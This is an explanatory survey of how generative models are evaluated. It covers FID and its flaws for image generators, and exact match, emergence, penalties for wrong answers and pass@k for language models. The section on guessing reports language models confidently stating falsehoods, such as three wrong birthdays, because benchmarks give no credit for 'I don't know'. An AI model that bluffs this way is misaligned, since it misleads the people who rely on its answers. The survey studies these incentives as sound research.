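Researchers can't check a generated image against a correct answer, as they can with a classifier's guess, because the generator is supposed to make new images, such as faces of people who don't exist. Instead, they compare a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. They want *fidelity*, meaning that each image looks real, and *variety*, meaning that the images together cover the range of the real set. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) combines both in one number, and lower is better.

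### From the Inception Score to FID

An earlier metric, the *Inception Score*, used a classifier called Inception-v3, which had learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The classifier gives each generated image x a probability p(k|x) of belonging to each category k, and p(k) is the average of these probabilities over all the generated images:

Inception Score = exp(average over images of Σ p(k|x) log(p(k|x) / p(k)))

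The sum runs over the categories. The score is high when the classifier assigns each image to one category with high probability and the images fall into many different categories. The formula doesn't use real images, so a generator that had learned one picture for each of the 1,000 categories and only repeated those pictures could get the maximum score of 1,000.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed FID to bring the real images in. It takes three steps:

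1. Run the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, but stop just before it names a category. At that point the network describes each image by 2,048 numbers, called features.
2. For each set of images, calculate the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
3. Treat each set as a normal distribution with that mean and covariance, and calculate the Fréchet distance between the two distributions.

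With μ for the means, Σ for the covariance matrices, and r and g for real and generated images, the formula is

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The first term is the squared distance between the means, and the second is zero when the covariances are equal. If there were only one feature, with standard deviation σ, this would reduce to

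FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on that feature.

| Generator | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.16 |

B gets the better score whatever the feature measures, but whether a viewer would agree depends on the feature. If it measures sharpness, B's images are blurrier or harsher than they should be, and people might notice that at once but see nothing wrong with A's. If it measures how old a face looks, B's small shift hardly matters, but A almost never generates children or very old people. About one real face in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the mean, while only about one in 16,000 of A's faces lies that far from it.

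Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities. They added noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, or mixed in unrelated ImageNet pictures, and FID rose steadily with the amount of damage. The Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. These results were good evidence that FID detects obvious faults, but the researchers didn't test whether it can rank two good generators.

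### What the features respond to

Inception-v3 learned its features by classifying images into ImageNet's categories, which include seat belts and bow ties but not people or faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped which parts of an image affected FID most, using faces from StyleGAN2, a generator trained on a portrait collection called FFHQ. The most influential areas were usually outside the face, where the classifier had detected a seat belt or another object in ImageNet's categories.

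This suggested a way to lower FID without making better pictures. In their first experiment, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected generated faces so that each ImageNet category was the classifier's top prediction for as many of them as of the real portraits. In the second, they generated 250,000 faces, weighted them to minimize FID, and drew 50,000 at random according to the weights. Neither experiment changed the generator. As a check, they recalculated the distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

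| Faces | FID | Distance with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 5.30 | 2.76 |
| Matched on the classifier's top guess | 4.70 | 2.74 |
| Weighted to minimise FID | 1.78 | 2.64 |

The weighted sample looked much like the random one, even though its FID was two-thirds lower. Researchers would normally consider a drop that large a breakthrough, and anyone should be able to see the difference. The highest-weighted and lowest-weighted faces included realistic and visibly flawed images in roughly equal proportions. On bedrooms, streets and other scenes, the same procedure cut FID by 72% and the CLIP distance by 11%, so there may have been a slight real improvement.

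A similar effect can arise in ordinary work, even when developers don't deliberately choose outputs this way. StyleGAN2 and Projected FastGAN are both *generative adversarial networks*, or GANs, which train a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. Projected FastGAN builds this second network on one already trained on ImageNet. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared versions of the two GANs with similar FIDs, Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted. The CLIP distance also favoured StyleGAN2, by about 40%, which answers the objection that CLIP features are too insensitive to register a real difference. This looks like metric interference, because the network that guided Projected FastGAN's training and the one used to calculate FID had both learned ImageNet's categories.

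### The human study of 2023

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared FID with human judgment on a much larger scale. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models, using the settings that gave each model its lowest FID. The models were trained on four datasets: CIFAR10 (small pictures of objects and animals), ImageNet, bedrooms, and the FFHQ portraits. More than 1,000 paid participants then viewed generated and training images one at a time and judged whether each was real or fake. From the 207,000 responses, the researchers calculated each model's *human error rate*, the share of images that people judged wrongly.

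*Diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, made the images that people most often mistook for real on three of the four datasets. On the portraits, they tied with GANs and another type of model. But FID often ranked GANs ahead of diffusion models. Outside CIFAR10, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between people's error rate and any common metric that used Inception's features.

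Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images, made the Fréchet distance agree with people's judgments. Changing the formula but keeping the same features made almost no difference to the ranking. The main fault was therefore in the features, which the formula does not specify. DINOv2's advantage may be somewhat overstated, because Stein and colleagues chose it after comparing several networks on the same generative models, with only 8 to 13 models per dataset.

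The human error rate measures only fidelity, so diffusion models might have had worse FIDs because their images lacked variety. Stein and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by computing the Vendi score, which estimates how varied a set of images is, within each category. Most diffusion models came closer than GigaGAN to the variety of the real photographs, yet GigaGAN had a better FID. A lack of variety therefore can't explain why FID and the human error rate disagree.

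### Sample size and resizing

FID also depends on how many images are used to compute it. For the same StyleGAN2 portraits, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, 8.31 with 10,000 of each, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features contains about 2.1 million separate numbers. Estimates of these numbers from a small sample are inaccurate, and the errors increase the measured distance.

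Always using 50,000 images makes scores more comparable, but it doesn't remove the problem. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that for N generated images

expected FID ≈ FID∞ + K/N

where FID∞ is the score that an unlimited number of images would give, and K differs from one generator to another. Suppose that generator A has an FID∞ of 5.0 and a K of 50,000, while B has 5.5 and 20,000. With 50,000 images, A scores 6.0 and B scores 5.9, so the worse generator wins. Chong and Forsyth trained the same GAN design twice and found that the order of the two copies depended on N. They recommend calculating FID for several values of N and extending the line to 1/N = 0. In the StyleGAN2 example, a line through the first and last figures gives a limit of about 4.6, so sampling error added about 0.7 to the score of 5.30. That is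 too little to hide a large improvement but enough to reorder close rivals.

Image processing also affects FID scores. Inception-v3 needs pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so a program has to resize them first. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the two most common FID programs shrank images without blurring them first, which leaves jagged edges and changes the features. If the training images are compressed JPEG files, saving the generated images as JPEGs can improve FID, because the generator doesn't fully reproduce the traces of compression. The portraits that scored 5.30 with the TensorFlow version of Inception-v3 scored 3.69 with the PyTorch version. Parmar and colleagues released a standard program, clean-fid, much as Post had released SacreBLEU for translation.

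### The case for FID

A generator that repeatedly produced one flawless face would do very well in a test like the one Stein and colleagues ran. GANs are prone to a milder form of this fault, called mode collapse, in which they produce only a few kinds of picture. People who judge images one at a time can't detect it, but it worsens a generator's FID. In the one-feature example, a generator with the right mean and no variation would score 1, four times as bad as A.

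Developers can also deliberately trade variety for fidelity. Many diffusion models have a setting called *guidance*, which makes each image fit its category more strongly. Stein and colleagues compared two levels of guidance in a model called DiT. People mistook images from the stronger setting for real ones more often, but those images varied less within each category. The weaker setting scored better on the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features. That ranking isn't necessarily wrong, since someone who wants many different pictures of dogs might also prefer the weaker setting.

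Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still considered FID reliable for detecting failed training runs and for tracking progress within a single run. They also thought it generally worked for choosing settings, based partly on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models. They trusted it much less for comparing different designs or training methods. Callison-Burch and colleagues gave similar advice about BLEU.

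Even with a perfect feature extractor, a generator that simply reproduced its training images would get an excellent FID, because its output would have high fidelity and variety. Stein and colleagues found copied training images in the output of most of their CIFAR10 models, and none of the metrics designed to detect copying did so reliably.

### Metrics in 2025 and 2026

FID remains the dominant benchmark in image generation, according to *CADMA* (2026), which repeats the old complaint that a better score doesn't show whether fidelity or variety improved. But papers now often report other metrics alongside it. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025) reports FID with both Inception and DINOv2 features and adds separate scores for fidelity and variety. It also tests whether images match their prompts, using CLIPScore and other metrics, and scores images with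 several models trained on human preferences, such as PickScore and ImageReward.

Text-to-image systems need the extra metrics because FID ignores the prompts. Shuffling the images so that every prompt had the wrong one would not change FID. Combining FID with CLIPScore doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) fitted a weighted sum of the two on one dataset, but on another the sum ranked images less accurately than either metric alone. *BAFIS* (2026) found that FID conflicted with people's votes on text-to-image models, particularly for DALL-E 3, which consistently came last in the voting.

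The newer metrics have their own faults. *MIBE* (2026) tested 12 of them on images that had to show particular people or objects together. All four families, including the models trained on human preferences, agreed only weakly with human judgments. Such models also score one image at a time, so they can't detect missing variety. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) cites a case in which the setting with the lowest FID had the worst average ImageReward score. That result is a warning about FID, but it would also be expected if the setting gave up fidelity to gain variety.

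Some researchers want to replace the FID formula because two sets of images can have the same feature mean and covariance and still look nothing alike. *What FID Hides* (2026) demonstrates this with 512 images of visual noise that get a better FID than 512 real photographs. In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose comparing the whole distributions along many single directions, which only requires sorting numbers. Their metric needs 5,000 images where FID needs 50,000, and it is harder to fool by matching means and covariances. It can still have the feature extractor's blind spots.

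### Training generators on the distance

For years, developers lowered FID only indirectly, by trying out designs and keeping those that scored well. Calculating it takes tens of thousands of images, far too many for each step of training. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, found a way round this. At each step the generator makes about 1,000 images, and the program uses them to update a running average of the feature means:

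new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × average of the latest images

The method also keeps running averages of the figures needed to calculate the covariance. It uses these averages to compute the distance, but adjusts the generator only through the latest images. This lowered a small ImageNet generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.81, whereas without the running averages its FID worsened to 3.84.

ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are real photographs, have an FID of 1.68 when compared with the training images. Several generators have achieved a lower, and therefore better, FID without training on it directly, although people can still tell their images from real ones.

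Yang and colleagues also trained the generator on distances in other feature spaces. SigLIP is a network trained on pictures and text, and MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. None of these generators was trained on CLIP features. In the table, a distance of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training set as the real validation images are.

| Trained on features from | FID | CLIP distance | Average distance, six networks |
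|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception features alone gave the best FID but barely changed the CLIP distance. Training on SigLIP features more than doubled FID, yet Yang and colleagues thought the generators trained on newer features produced objects with better structure. A researcher who kept only changes that lowered FID would have rejected the SigLIP version.

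They then asked 17 people to compare sets of nine pictures from the same category, and collected 2,929 votes on which set looked more realistic. In all three families of generator, people preferred the versions trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE together to the originals, but they still preferred real photographs to the best generator's pictures. Training on Fréchet distances can therefore improve images in ways that people notice. But the vote didn't include generators trained on Inception alone, so it doesn't show how optimising ordinary FID affects human ratings.

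The extra training also seems to have increased variety. For generated images, *precision* is roughly the share that lie close to real images in a feature space, and *recall* is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. In the largest generator from the same family, recall rose from 0.59 to 0.68 and precision fell from 0.80 to 0.77. Real validation images have a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.75, so the original generator's images had been too typical and not varied enough. However, Stein and colleagues had found that these two measures don't cleanly separate variety from fidelity.

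Optimising a generator harder for Inception-based scores can make its images worse. Yang and colleagues trained the small generator further to improve these scores, using a learning rate 100 times the usual one. Its Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and its FID was 2.09, still better than before the extra training. But the images had unnatural colours and obvious flaws, and the average distance over the six networks rose to 50.66.

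In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) left a small generator unchanged and added one fixed pattern of noise, chosen to minimise FID, to all its images. The noise was clearly visible, but FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56. They call this *Fréchet hacking*, a case of Goodhart's law. Training another generator for longer on Inception features improved the distance on those features by 29.4% but worsened the CLIP distance by 8.5%.

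To fix this, they add a feature extractor that keeps changing. It learns to find the remaining differences between real and generated images, while the generator learns to remove them. For one mid-sized generator, this cut the distance from 5.46 to 3.20, averaged over three networks that were not used in training.

Other researchers have also trained models on these distances. Marshall et al. (2026), in *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, apply Yang and colleagues' method to medical images. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) uses FID as a reward for reinforcement learning, scoring each image by how much adding similar images would lower the set's FID. An image can then earn a high reward for supplying something the rest of the set lacks, even if a person would find it unremarkable on its own.

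## Partial credit, penalties and repeated attempts in scoring language models

Most tests of language models use questions with known answers. A program checks whether an answer matches the reference, or whether code passes its tests, and reports the share of successes. The test's designers still have to decide whether a nearly correct answer gets partial credit, whether a wrong answer scores lower than no answer, and how many attempts a model gets. Any of these decisions can change which model scores highest.

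### Exact match

*Exact match* gives a model one point if its whole answer is identical to the reference and nothing otherwise. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose that the right answer has L tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

probability of an exact match = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens:

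| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of right tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds two correct tokens per answer but barely raises the score, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than one correct token and raises the score by more than 0.5. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

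Both scores rank these four models in the same order, but the rankings can differ if one model's errors cluster. A model that gets one answer in ten completely wrong and the rest completely right has 90% of its tokens right and 90% exact matches. Another model that gets a single token wrong in half of its answers has 95% of its tokens right but only 50% exact matches. The first model is better for sums, but the second might be better for drafts that somebody will correct anyway.

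### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collects dozens of examples from published results. On a test of simple arithmetic, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

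One test was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later passed it at 540 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted failure. Such unpredictability worried people who work on AI safety, because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability that smaller ones showed no sign of.

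Wei and colleagues knew that exact match could hide gradual improvement. On six of the tasks, they measured the models' *loss*, which is lower when a model gives the right text a higher probability. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps in scores, because many of them occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

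Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metrics had created most of the jumps. They started from the usual finding that loss falls smoothly as models grow. If N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants with α below zero, then

loss per token = (N/c)^α

chance of getting a token right = e^(−loss)

chance of an exact match = e^(−L × loss)

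If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, its chance of an exact match on an answer of L tokens is p^L. When L is large, a smooth fall in loss looks like a jump in the exact-match score. If the metric instead counts the tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to correct the answer, the expected count is about L(1 − p), which falls smoothly as p rises.

They tested this on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Scored by exact match, the models improved abruptly with size on the longer answers. When they counted token edits in the same outputs, the improvement was gradual. They then generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance under exact match. A small test can miss a weak ability, because a model that gets one answer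 in a thousand right will usually score zero on 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the jumps that Wei had identified there by hand appeared under either exact match or a metric that gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option in a multiple-choice question. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues got better evidence by rescoring LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks where it had shown a jump. When they scored the same model with the *Brier score*, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

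Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. Small image classifiers improve steadily at recognising handwritten digits as they get larger. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every digit in a set correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew. They did the same with networks that compress and rebuild photographs, by counting a photograph as rebuilt only if the error was below a cut-off.

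These experiments show that a metric can produce an apparent jump, and that this happened in arithmetic, but they can't show that every jump has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their paper should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Jason Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that exact match is often what people want. The answer to 15 + 23 is 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and not very useful. That is a good reason to report exact match, but it leaves open whether anything abrupt happened inside the model, which was Schaeffer and colleagues' question. Wei's other argument does bear on that question. On a task of transcribing words from the phonetic alphabet, the loss curve itself bent sharply at a certain model size, and some tasks jumped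 even under metrics that give partial credit.

The definition of a jump is also open to dispute. To search BIG-Bench automatically, Schaeffer and colleagues had used an emergence score. For a model family whose results improve with size, it is

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step between neighbouring sizes)

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps between them are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median squared step is 100. The emergence score is the full range of 85 points divided by the square root of that median, which gives 8.5. This is below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used, although most people would call the last step a jump.

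Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether the choice of metric explains sudden gains in ability. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them at many points during training. On MMLU, accuracy stayed near 25%, the level of guessing among four options, until the loss on the training text fell to about 2.2, and then it rose. The threshold was about the same for all three model sizes, and for Chinese exam questions and school mathematics problems. It remained when the researchers replaced accuracy on the exam questions with a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the right option. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so the result is better evidence that an ability can be hard to foresee than that it appears suddenly.

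The Brier score in the same experiment began to improve before the threshold. This doesn't necessarily support Schaeffer and colleagues, because a Brier score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the answers. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random and gives it a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better). A model that gives each option a probability of 25% is no better at identifying the right answer, but it scores 0.75 because it isn't overconfident.

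In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues found that a model's score on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong answer 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.06 and 0.08. The probability of the right answer has tripled, but the score on that question has fallen from one to zero.

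In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that continuous metrics were probably better for forecasting. A later study qualifies this by showing that a metric can be continuous and still be hard to predict. It measured how closely the results on each question followed the computing power used in training. On a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the metric was the log-probability of the right answer alone, but for only 40% when the right answer was compared with the other options. Using the Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore the relationship.

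Chance in training also causes jumps. Researchers usually train one model of each size, because large models are expensive. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times with different random starting points. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models succeeding and others failing almost completely.

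Suppose a successful model scores 90% and a failed one scores zero, and the chance that a model succeeds is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. The average score rises steadily from 18% to 72%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size may well see 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%. The jump is real, since the third model can do something the second can't, but it doesn't mark the size at which the ability becomes possible.

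Zhao and colleagues also checked whether exact match had created the clusters. They replaced it with a continuous metric, the largest loss on any single token in the answer, and the clusters remained. They also found clusters in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its final layers with 80 random starting points and training each version further on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. One group of models scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while the other group reached at least 25%. A version with three times as many parameters learned the format every time. Resetting part of a finished model is only a rough substitute for training a new one from scratch, but training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost far too much.

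### Predicting exact match

Developers want to know whether they can use small models to predict how a large one will score. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could do this for exact match. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published data and found that performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an experiment with 25 collections of training text in which metrics based on the probability of the right answer made several popular benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the full computing power.

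Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to keep the original metric. They made the questions easier by giving models part of a worked solution. In one version the model sees the beginning of the solution, and in another it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. A third version mixes in the predictions of a stronger model. Small models that score zero on the original questions then get some of them right, and accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. In its simplest form, the formula they fitted is

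accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(aC + bH + d))

where C is the logarithm of the computing power used in training, H is the amount of help, and a, b and d are constants. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

They fitted a fuller version of the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, then used it to predict the score of a model trained with a thousand times as many on school mathematics problems. The prediction was within three percentage points of the true score, 25.9%. Ordinary extrapolation from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The main results leave out cases where every model scored zero on the original test, so they don't show how often the method predicts an improvement that never happens. The method also needs worked solutions or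 a stronger model, and neither may exist for the abilities that people most want to predict.

Hints also widened the score gaps between models of nearly equal ability, which made the models easier to tell apart. One attempt per question with a hint ranked such models about as accurately as five attempts without a hint.

By late 2026 neither side's original position had fully held up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and inside models during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the sensible point that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds with a different metric, a different prompt and different subsets of the questions.

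### Guessing and "I don't know"

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep stating falsehoods confidently partly because scoring gives no credit for "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model that guesses at random on 1,000 such questions will get about three right, so it will rank above an otherwise identical model that says it doesn't know.

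The researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. These included MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and SWE-bench, where models repair real software. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade each answer on a scale from 1 to 10. An honest "I don't know" might still score below an answer containing made-up facts.

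They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, then

right answer = 1 point

"I don't know" = 0 points

wrong answer = −t/(1 − t) points

The expected score for answering is q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer only when its confidence, q, is above the threshold, t. This table gives the expected score for a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

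| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | answer |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | abstain |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 | abstain |

(The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula makes it 3.)

Standardized exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers who study hallucinations had also tried penalties on language models, mostly without stating the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues want every question to state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, whoever sets the penalty decides the ranking, because higher penalties favor models that abstain more often. If the threshold is stated, one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

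They also want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little if models still lost points for admitting uncertainty on the many tests that developers advertise.

In the post announcing the paper, OpenAI illustrated the problem with results from SimpleQA, its set of short factual questions. The first three columns below are OpenAI's figures, in percent, and the last two show scores after subtracting the penalties for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75.

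| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, although three quarters of its answers are false. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the order. The instructions didn't mention a penalty, so the last two columns don't show how the models would have done if they had. The comparison also doesn't show that right/wrong marking made o4-mini guess, since the two models differ in many other ways.

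Later tests have begun to subtract points for errors from the main score. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that the company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, takes away one point for each wrong answer and reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100. At its launch, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored zero, higher than all but those three models. Because such a program is useless, the score needs to appear alongside the share of questions that a model got right.

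Kalai and colleagues prove what the best test-taker would do, but they don't measure how much benchmark scores shape the training of models. The link is plausible, because developers compete on these scores and one common form of training uses the same marking scheme as its reward. But benchmark scores aren't the only pressure towards confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference from them. Changing the rules for benchmarks wouldn't change that preference.

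Marking also can't explain why models produce falsehoods in the first place. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained to imitate text will make errors on arbitrary facts, even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Guessing under exam rules would then be one reason later training fails to remove these errors.

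A penalty also works only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right. The paper reproduces a chart in which GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. A model with poor estimates would abstain on the wrong questions whatever the threshold, which is one reason researchers work on hallucination detectors. The scheme has only three outcomes, so it deducts the same number of points for a date that is off by a day as for a dangerous dose of medicine. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the three-way split a "false trichotomy".

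### Several attempts

Researchers who test models on programming often let them try each problem several times. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. As with top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the failures don't count against it. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

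In practice nobody knows p, so researchers make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then work out how often a random choice of k attempts would include a success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c failures) / (ways to choose k of all n attempts)

With ten attempts, two of them correct, and k = 5, this is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

Which model scores higher can depend on k. Suppose model A always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. Model B can solve 60% of them, but each attempt has a 0.25 probability of success.

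| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A programmer with good automatic tests can run model B eight times and keep whichever program passes. Someone who asks for advice and can't check it gets one answer, so they should prefer model A.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

This difference is central to a dispute that began in 2025. Developers use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) to improve language models at mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Many researchers believed that this method led models to discover new ways of reasoning, as game-playing programs had discovered new strategies.

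Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, using tests of mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. On a harder test, one trained model led by nearly 30% on a single attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

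Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but less able to solve others that it could solve occasionally. Two further results supported this. The original models gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote, so they could already produce these solutions before training. Unlike RLVR, *distillation*, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, raised the number of problems solved at large k.

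With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random will solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to some of the hardest problems, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original and trained models had each solved 25 of these. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. On the AIME, the original model had a valid solution in five of six clear cases and the trained model in four of six. These samples are small, but they give no sign that luck helped the original model more. The trained models also lost their lead in programming, where a program is very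 unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident.

Later researchers disputed how to read these curves. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) summarises several replies. Wen and colleagues argue that RLVR improves the reasoning itself, which a score based only on final answers doesn't capture. Liu and colleagues contend that longer training on more varied problems does extend what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues are closer to Yue, and treat RLVR as a conservative reweighting of solutions the model can already produce.

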